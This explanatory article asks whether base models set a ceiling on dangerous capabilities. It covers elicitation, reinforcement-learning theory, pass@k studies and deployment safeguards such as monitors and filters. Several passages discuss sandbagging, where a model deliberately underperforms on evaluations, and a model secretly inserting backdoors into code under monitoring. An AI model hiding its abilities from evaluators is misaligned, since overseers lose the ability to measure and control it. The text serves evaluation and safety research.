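# Base models as the capability bound in dangerous-capability evaluations

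## Base models, elicited variants and released products

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would contribute to serious harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen, breaking into computer systems or taking over the work of AI researchers. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and their own policies, along with some laws, base safeguards on what the model can do. A model exists in several versions: the raw network, variants that engineers have trained or equipped to score as high as possible, and the product that customers use. These versions can score very differently on the same test, so a developer or regulator has to decide which score to use when setting safeguards.

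### How a model is built

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how well this has worked. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, calculated on text held out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

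*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of how six open models were trained, from the first stage to the last. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team reports that this stage gives the model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computing power. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because questions in exam papers are often followed by other questions.

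Some developers now add a stage before they turn the pretrained model into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data, and notes that the term has no standard meaning. The K2 Team trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase, including records of AI agents at work. The objective is still next-token prediction, so the resulting network still counts as a base model (the K2 Team calls its own "the mid-trained base"). A base model may therefore have already been trained on assistant-like text.

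All training after the base model is called post-training. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the network on requests paired with good responses. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Safety training applies the same techniques to make the model refuse harmful requests. Developers use these methods in different orders. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and one variant of OLMo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

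Safety training makes a model's capabilities harder to measure, because a refusal scores the same as a failure. Developers therefore also make a helpful-only model, a variant post-trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, no helpful snapshot from before safety training exists, and the developer has to build the helpful-only version deliberately.

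The released product adds filters, tools and system settings to the weights, and these can greatly change how the model performs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Mythos is for vetted users, while Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, a detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces. Fable therefore performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on cyber tasks, although it has the weights of the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released at that point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same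 arrangement for the successors.

### Evaluations and thresholds

Evaluators cannot reasonably test a model by asking it to help build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual approach. Evaluators work out how AI could cause harm, identify the precursor abilities a model would show before it became dangerous, design proxy tasks for those abilities, and have the model attempt them. If it succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. This approach assumes that precursors appear early enough to act on.

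Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in the main fields of biology, cybersecurity and AI research. In biology, two long virology tasks test whether the model can design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Refusals tend to lower scores on this kind of test, so several of the scores in that group came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. In cybersecurity, the model received 50 categories of crash in the Firefox 147 browser and had to turn one into a working attack that copies a secret file. The test set-up lacked the browser's outer defences, and the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. In AI research, the CoBench test gives the model the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in Anthropic's own systems. The model must find the cause of a real fault that the company's engineers solved. Mythos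 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

None of these scores alone settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework or law calls for stronger safeguards. Developers usually define thresholds by what a model can do in the world. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 can do this, but treats the threshold as crossed. It therefore uses real-time filters, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. A model reaches the AI research threshold if it can fully replace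 the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold.

OpenAI gives its models a separate named level in each field. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. This means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

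### Elicitation

Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes for it. One is to simulate a human adversary who would adapt the model to a dangerous task. The other is to address the risk that the model itself could perform worse in the test than in use. The extreme case of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

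The means run from weak to strong, roughly as follows.

1. Prompting changes only the text that goes in. With a base model this usually means a few worked examples for the network to continue.
2. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.
3. More computation lets the model reason for longer or answer many times over. The usual measure for the latter is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If every attempt had an independent one-in-five chance, pass@1 would be 20% and pass@10 would be 89%.
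4. Steering adds a vector to the network's internal activations while it runs. The weights stay as they are.
5. Fine-tuning changes the weights, by further training on tasks like those in the test.

The ranking has exceptions. *The Elicitation Game* tested models with deliberately hidden abilities and found that prompting recovered those abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering did not. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible.

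Fine-tuning also raises a difficulty, because enough of it can teach a model something new. The term "latent capability" therefore refers to an ability that the model does not show by default but does show after an intervention too small to have taught it. How small the intervention must be is debatable.

The maximally elicited variant is the version that scores highest after a stated elicitation effort. It is maximal only relative to that effort, because a better prompt may be found later. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

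The elicitation gap is the score reached with a stated stronger effort minus the score first measured, on the same tasks. For example, ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in attacking the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, using 16 markers of progress. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 markers in one uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it gave up early. The gap of 0.81 markers compares only these two efforts, and a third might well widen it.

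### An invented example

Suppose a developer uses a set of tasks as a proxy for a dangerous ability, and its policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50%. The developer tests four versions of one model, all from the same pretraining run. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Version tested (invented figures) | Score | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | 10% | Below |
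| Base model, prompted | 25% | Below |
| Helpful-only model | 55% | Above |
| Fine-tuned variant | 70% | Above |

A company that tested only its product would report a score 40 points below the danger threshold, but the fine-tuned variant would score 20 points above it. The elicitation gap also depends on which version is measured first. It is 60 points starting from the product and 15 starting from the helpful-only model. Which versions count as safe depends on where the threshold is set. At 60%, the helpful-only model would pass, while at 20% even the prompted base model would be over.

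The low scores may also have different causes. The base model might lack the ability, or have it but not stay on task. The product might be able to do the task but refuse.

### What a model can do and what a deployment allows

That last possibility is a reason to keep two questions apart: can this model do it, and will this deployment let someone do it? *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) combines them by multiplication, estimating a model's effective dangerous capability as its willingness to respond to dangerous questions times its ability, with ability measured on harmless questions from related fields. In the invented example, a product with all of the helpful-only model's 55% ability that complied with 18% of requests would score about 10%. The same 10% could come from a weak model that never refuses, and the two cases call for quite different precautions. (The toolkit's measure is a proxy,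 as the paper admits. A model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones will look more dangerous than it is.)

Bowen and colleagues judge whether a model is safe to release by its dangerous abilities and how firmly it refuses harmful requests. A model with no dangerous ability and firm refusals is probably safe to release in any form, including with open weights. A model with no dangerous ability but weak refusals may still be safe to deploy, though its developer should fix the refusals before building anything stronger. A dangerous model that refuses firmly may be acceptable behind a controlled interface, provided nobody gets the weights. A dangerous model that complies with harmful requests should not be released until its safeguards improve.

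Evaluators increasingly test models both with and without safeguards. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off because it considered the underlying ability most relevant to the risk assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biology tests on a single set of weights in several configurations, from one with no biological safeguards to the full production system. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, a fault that testing only the production system would have missed. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

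### Three candidate answers

Which version, then, should a developer hold against the threshold?

One option is to evaluate the released product. People outside the company normally use a model through a product with refusals, filters and monitoring, so any harm they do with it happens with those safeguards in place. Evaluating the product gives developers credit for safeguards that work, and so a reason to build them, whereas a rule based only on the unprotected network treats well-guarded and unguarded models alike. A product can also be more capable than the laboratory version because it may come with search, code execution and connections to other software. Testing the weights alone would miss what customers can do with these tools.

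Advocates of the maximally elicited variant can reply that thresholds exist because of determined people, who will not accept a model's default settings. Bowen and colleagues describe how such people can write prompts that get past refusals, misuse the fine-tuning services that companies sell, or steal the weights. If the weights are open, they can train the refusals away. The evaluator should therefore work at least as hard as the adversary would, and judge the best score that results. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill on each side, arguing that a hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, are probably more skilled, and can use every technique that the terrorists could read about. On this view, testing a raw base model that loses track of a long task gives little evidence of what such an adversary could do, and testing a product that refuses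 the task gives even less.

The remaining answer is the base model, from which all these variants derive. If pretraining supplies nearly all of the knowledge and skill, and post-training mostly determines which of it shows, then the base model's ability is a ceiling on every later version, including versions that nobody has built yet. Unlike a maximal score, a true ceiling would not go out of date when someone invents a better scaffold. The developer could also measure it before safety training introduced refusals or later training could produce sandbagging. It would have to measure what the network can produce by any means, so the 25% in the invented example would not establish the ceiling. This answer depends on the premise that post-training adds little of its own, which both a formal argument and experimental evidence support.

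## The argument that the base model sets the ceiling

One version of this argument grew out of a worry that tests can miss abilities a model still has. In 2024, Google DeepMind ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on models already trained with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which rewards the answers that a human or AI judge prefers. Because such training can stop a model from displaying an ability without removing it, a proposal circulated among AI safety researchers that year to test the base models as well.

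The proposer's analogy was a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and punish it for winning. A simple test would rate the trained program far below its base model because it generally finds a way to lose, but it still has its chess knowledge. It might even be superhuman, since losing narrowly to opponents of every strength takes more skill than those opponents have.

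Testing the base model solves only part of this problem. It catches an ability that training has hidden, but not one that training has both strengthened and hidden, as could happen with a program rewarded for close games. In that case, the base model's rating would understate what the trained weights can do, and the proposer had no remedy for this.

Critics replied that developers don't want to suppress the abilities that matter most. Customers pay for software engineering and autonomous agents, so training improves both. The critics accepted that a model might refuse or make little effort on bioweapons or cybercrime tasks, but they expected a small amount of fine-tuning to fix that. They also thought base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks, even with a lot of prompting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found GPT-4's base model weak as an agent. The critics preferred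 to test a helpful-only model. The proposer agreed that a helpful-only model would outscore the base model, possibly by a wide margin, but was a little worried about anyone training one.

There were still fair reasons to explore base models. Much of the chess in pretraining data is in the standard notation for recording games, so a base model should play better when it continues a game record than when it answers a question about a position. People who used GPT-4's base model as a writing aid also reported that it identified them from their drafts. This evidence is anecdotal, but a fixed set of test tasks would probably miss an ability like that. None of this is a reason to treat a base model's score as a ceiling, and by the end of the exchange neither side was doing so. If the base model does set a ceiling, it must be through what the network could produce, which is the subject of the formal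 argument.

### Reweighting

Take a prompt *x* and a complete response *y*. The base model gives that response some probability, π_base(y|x), and a grader gives it a reward, r(x,y). Reinforcement learning looks for a new model with a high average reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A large β makes drift expensive. If the network could represent any set of probabilities at all, exactly one would maximise reward minus penalty:

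`π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)`

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix the prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses, and add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response and setting the result to zero gives:

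`r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + 1) + λ = 0`

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_base(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists published this result in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Under this formula, a response with zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after training, and two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor and lowers the probability of every wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with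 its wrong answers removed. Anyone with the base model, a reliable answer checker and unlimited time could get the same results by sampling responses and discarding the wrong ones, so on this view reinforcement learning only saves time.

Actual training differs from this picture in several ways. As Dymetman notes, some recent recipes drop the penalty, so their objective no longer favours staying close to the base model. Real networks cannot represent every set of probabilities, and training them hard for correctness tends to make them repeat a few correct responses. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. Most importantly for misuse, the formula does not cover supervised fine-tuning on outside demonstrations. Training a model on a laboratory's unpublished protocols adds information, and the reweighting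 argument does not limit how much.

### Why a ceiling needs a budget

Even where the formula holds exactly, it does not bound anything by itself. A language model computes next-token probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite string therefore has a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. This includes a correct answer to any question that has a written answer. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, so the "set of outputs the base model could already produce" is the same however capable the model is. Wu and colleagues are surely right that reinforcement learning is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, but the formula does not rule it out.

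For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman gives the success rate at the optimum. If the base model succeeds with probability *c*, and *m* stands for exp(1/β), the new rate is:

`c·m / (1 − c + c·m)`

This tends to 100% as β shrinks, from any starting rate above zero. The table works it out for two values of β.

| Base model's success rate | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
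| 1 in 2,700 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% |

The second row shows roughly what an evaluator can rule out with a serious effort. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all 8,192 independent attempts at a question, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A model with a rate just under that limit would look completely unable to answer the question, yet the optimum at β = 0.1 would answer correctly nearly nine times in ten.

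Training does not jump straight to the optimum, because it can reinforce a success only after sampling one. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient, roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high-reward one turns up by chance. For a simplified class of models, they prove that this number sets a minimum running time for any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model, up to a cap that depends on β. A success that the base model produces once in a trillion responses is therefore out of reach for a training run limited to a million samples.

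Finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so a useful definition of the ceiling has to be relative to a sampling budget. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses the term "effective" support for whether successful responses are likely enough for someone to find them in a feasible number of attempts with a given sampling method.

An experiment with toy models shows how easily a limit set by the training budget can be mistaken for one set by the base model. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed twice, a hammer is the better bet. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, reinforcement learning taught it in none of 90 runs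 and made it rarer still. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs on models at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch.

They could predict this from the base model alone. Their algorithm learns from groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds. A run had even odds of learning the switch when about 35 such groups were expected, and predictions based on this count gave 15.1 successes among those 20 runs. This is encouraging for estimating a ceiling in advance, although the largest of these models had only 85 million parameters (weights). A model can also learn to switch on one task from successes on others. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the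 general habit from other rules.

Larger models also stall when successes are too rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), an unmodified 8-billion-parameter base model failed completely to learn a behaviour that it almost never produced on its own. But a failed training run is weak evidence of a ceiling, because a standard algorithm can fail even when the base model already produces good responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that REINFORCE, the simplest method of this type, can make good responses exponentially rarer during training than they were in the base model, with or without a penalty for drifting from that model.

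The quality of the feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified setting in which each prompt has one correct response. If the grader marks only complete responses, the number of marks training needs is inversely proportional to the base model's success rate. Where the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Marking each token as it appears removes the exponential growth. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ complete answers to search, but someone told after each guess whether it was right needs at most 200 guesses. An expert who can see where an attempt goes wrong therefore greatly raises the ceiling for the same model weights.

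A base model may also have every skill a task requires but never combine them. Qu tested small language models on tasks that combine several simple operations. Some could perform each operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, so reinforcement learning did not improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined examples, reinforcement learning produced large gains. A base model's score of zero on a dangerous task with many parts may therefore be weak evidence of what it could do after further training, so evaluators also need to test the parts.

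### Why "only surfacing" can mean a large rise in danger

Even if the strict version of the premise is true, and post-training only makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, it can greatly increase the model's chance of completing a long task. In a harmful project of 50 steps, where each step depends on the one before and a single error ruins the whole, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Someone using the first model would need 194 attempts on average for one success, while someone using the second would need fewer than two. The second model is more than a hundred times as likely to finish the project, even though the first could already perform every step.

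In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 7 steps when *p* is 90% and 69 when *p* is 99%.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show how real models depart from them. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for a running total as more words came in, so the prompt contained both the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones, which made long tasks harder than the simple formula implies. Seeing earlier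 errors did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3, working without written reasoning, could not manage even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Both models are post-trained, so the comparison does not directly measure a base model, but it shows how much the length of task a model can complete may increase without any additional knowledge.

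Self-correction can make an agent more reliable. When a program fails to compile, the agent can see the error and try again, so a step that succeeds 90% of the time may become nearly certain after a few tries. It can't do this when a wet-lab step fails without any visible sign. The danger added by extra reliability therefore depends on the task, and a developer cannot dismiss a gain from post-training just because the base model "already had" the skill. Thresholds concern what someone can accomplish with the model, and reliability may determine that on a long task.

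### What a measured score can bound

A failed evaluation does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because no evaluator can try every prompt, tool and training method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a security benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt with a new scaffold.

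A base model's score is a lower bound on the best performance anyone could reach from that model with a given budget and given outside information. In the invented example from the previous section, the scores of the helpful-only model and the fine-tuned variant are lower bounds on the same quantity. That best possible performance is, almost by definition, an upper bound on the performance of every later version built within those limits, but nobody measures it directly. The ceiling argument is most persuasive when applied to this unmeasured quantity, and it goes wrong when someone substitutes a measured score.

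A model's actual capabilities can therefore exceed its score by an unknown amount. Barnett and Thiergart say that protective measures have to cover more than the abilities a model has demonstrated, though nobody can be certain how much more. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins.

### When elicitation bounds risk

Joshua Clymer, in the essay on elicitation for Redwood Research, is more optimistic about upper bounds because the bound he seeks is narrower. He defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models could score on a measure of risk in one deployment. For example, if the risk is that a model secretly inserts backdoors into a company's code, the measure could be the number of backdoors per deployment. The developer builds programming problems on which a model can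 try to insert backdoors under monitoring, and has a team prompt the model to carry out its most promising attacks. Statistical methods then turn the results into a cautious estimate for the real deployment.

To get an upper bound, the developer substitutes a "bounding adversary" for the person or model it does not trust, and this substitute must pose no less danger than the original. Clymer calls replacing the human "human-bounding elicitation", as when he compares contractors with lone-wolf terrorists. The test team only has to elicit at least as much capability from the model as those attackers would.

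Generalisation-bounding elicitation guards against a model that does worse in the test than in use. It uses a stand-in, a version of the model that behaves as the real one might in a pessimistic case. A developer can prompt a helpful-only model and argue that its training has removed most reasons for underperforming, such as an aversion to harm. That training might not remove sandbagging that is limited to a few strategically important tests, so the developer may need to fine-tune on the dangerous task itself. Fine-tuning works only if a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms on the training examples, and if training both penalises and removes the behaviour.

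These conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. If a model is better at a task than its human graders, they may be unable to tell its best work from weaker work, and training will not reward the difference. Human demonstrations can also teach a strategy that suits the model badly. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. Clymer lists imitation of humans as a separate source of underperformance. Base models seem especially prone to this, since pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, even where they could do better.

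Both kinds of elicitation are easiest to justify when the deployment stays fixed. Other researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, so a model that was safe against last year's techniques may no longer be safe. Clymer doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". While the weights stay secure on its servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the score reaches a dangerous level. A developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so it has to forecast how much everyone else's methods will improve.

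## Comparisons by repeated sampling

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds ability by putting each question to the base and trained models hundreds of times and comparing pass@k at small and large *k*. If training only makes the base model's existing answers more likely, as the reweighting formula implies, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve problems that the base model fails on every attempt.

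Drawing exactly five answers to measure pass@5 gives a yes or no for each question, which depends heavily on luck. A steadier method is to draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* from the *n* would include at least one of them:

`pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 10 answers and 1 is correct. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 answers, 126 leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. Treating the observed rate of 1 in 10 as the true rate and computing 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 0.41, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A benchmark's score is the average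 of the pass@k estimates for its questions.

When *k* equals *n*, there is only one way to select the samples, so the estimate is again a yes or no. Many published curves end at this point, so the estimate loses the benefit of averaging at the right-hand end, where the base model tends to catch up.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate. For mathematics, it compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning to get the final answer right. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students. Yue and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per question on most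 benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. They also tested programming and questions about images, but the starting models for those tests were already instruction-tuned, so the results do not strictly concern base models.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models matched them after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually solved more. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. On AIME, some trained models scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models with one attempt but lower at the largest number of attempts. The results for programming and image tasks followed the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which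 the base model also solved.

Large *k* also gives a model many chances to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting it in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME, the researchers first removed 12 problems that the base model sometimes got right when told to answer without reasoning. Among the other 18, the base model solved seven hard ones. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the remaining six. The trained model solved six hard ones, four of them with valid reasoning.

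These numbers are small, and validity is hard to judge. One answer that the paper prints as correct adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. This is less of a concern for the programming results, since a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what reinforcement learning can reach, and that training often shrinks the set of solvable problems. Their figures support a rough tie between base and trained models better than shrinkage. When they trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms, the base model solved 69.1% of a held-out set within 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models finished slightly above the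 base model's 96.2%. In one run, however, longer training reduced coverage. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on the held-out set rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3 and tested it before and after on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 512 answers per problem. Training nearly doubled single-attempt accuracy, from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The grader checked only final answers, and the base model's were more varied (9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, against 8.0), so lucky guesses may partly explain why the base model caught up.

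*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains mathematically why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, can make a model lose problems that the base model could solve. The paper models a network as choosing among strategies that it shares across problems. In an invented example, 90 of 100 problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other 10 only with strategy B. A base model that picks each strategy half the time scores 50% on one attempt and 99.9% on ten. If training raises the probability of choosing A to 99%, the single-attempt score rises to 89%, but the ten-attempt score falls to 91%. The paper proves that once strategies specialise like this, every update that raises the single-attempt score lowers the success rate on some problem. It also proves that when the loss reaches the hardest problems, the base model must overtake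 the trained model as the number of attempts increases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. An evaluator who samples only the trained model could therefore miss rare successes that the base model still produces.

Yue and colleagues found one form of post-training that clearly beat the base model at every *k*. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, stayed well above its base model's curve. The reweighting argument does not apply to fine-tuning on outside demonstrations like these. The best evidence for a ceiling therefore concerns reinforcement learning rather than post-training as a whole.

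### Better sampling without training

Repeated sampling produces many answers that someone then has to sort through. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that instead tries to get one better answer from a base model, without training or an answer checker. The method favours complete responses to which the model assigns high probability, aiming to draw each one in proportion to its probability raised to the fourth power. Computing this for every possible response is infeasible, so the sampler writes a draft, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the rewrite depending on how the two versions' probabilities compare. It does this ten times for each block of text before moving on.

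Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses differs from the usual method of lowering the temperature, which sharpens probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can open with A, which has a single continuation and a total probability of 40%, or with B, which has three continuations of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 0.12, which favors A. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, which favors B, even though each response starting with B is less likely than the one starting with A. Karan and Du argue that whole-response sharpening helps reasoning because it avoids openings that look promising but have no single likely continuation.

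On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the new sampler. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 78.5%. On a programming benchmark, the base model with the sampler scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-trained model scored 53.7%, though the latter had trained only on mathematics. The sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. At large *k* its curve merged with the base model's, as one would expect from a method that only makes answers the base model can already produce more likely. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler for the same target, which matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

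The method helps less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on AIME. With the method, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems and 20.4% on the 2025 problems, while taking the most probable token at each step gave 20.0% and 23.3%. The method helped on MATH500, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three models.

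Substituting a few of the trained model's tokens worked much better. Zhang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. But a fixed rule for inserting "Wait", which the trained model also uses often, cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. The base model could evidently continue from the good decisions that training had supplied, but no simple rule that the team tried could replace them.

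With 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, about six percentage points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. If the lead over the base model is real, neither model's score at large *k* is an upper bound even on what the two models can do together.

### Problems out of the starting model's reach

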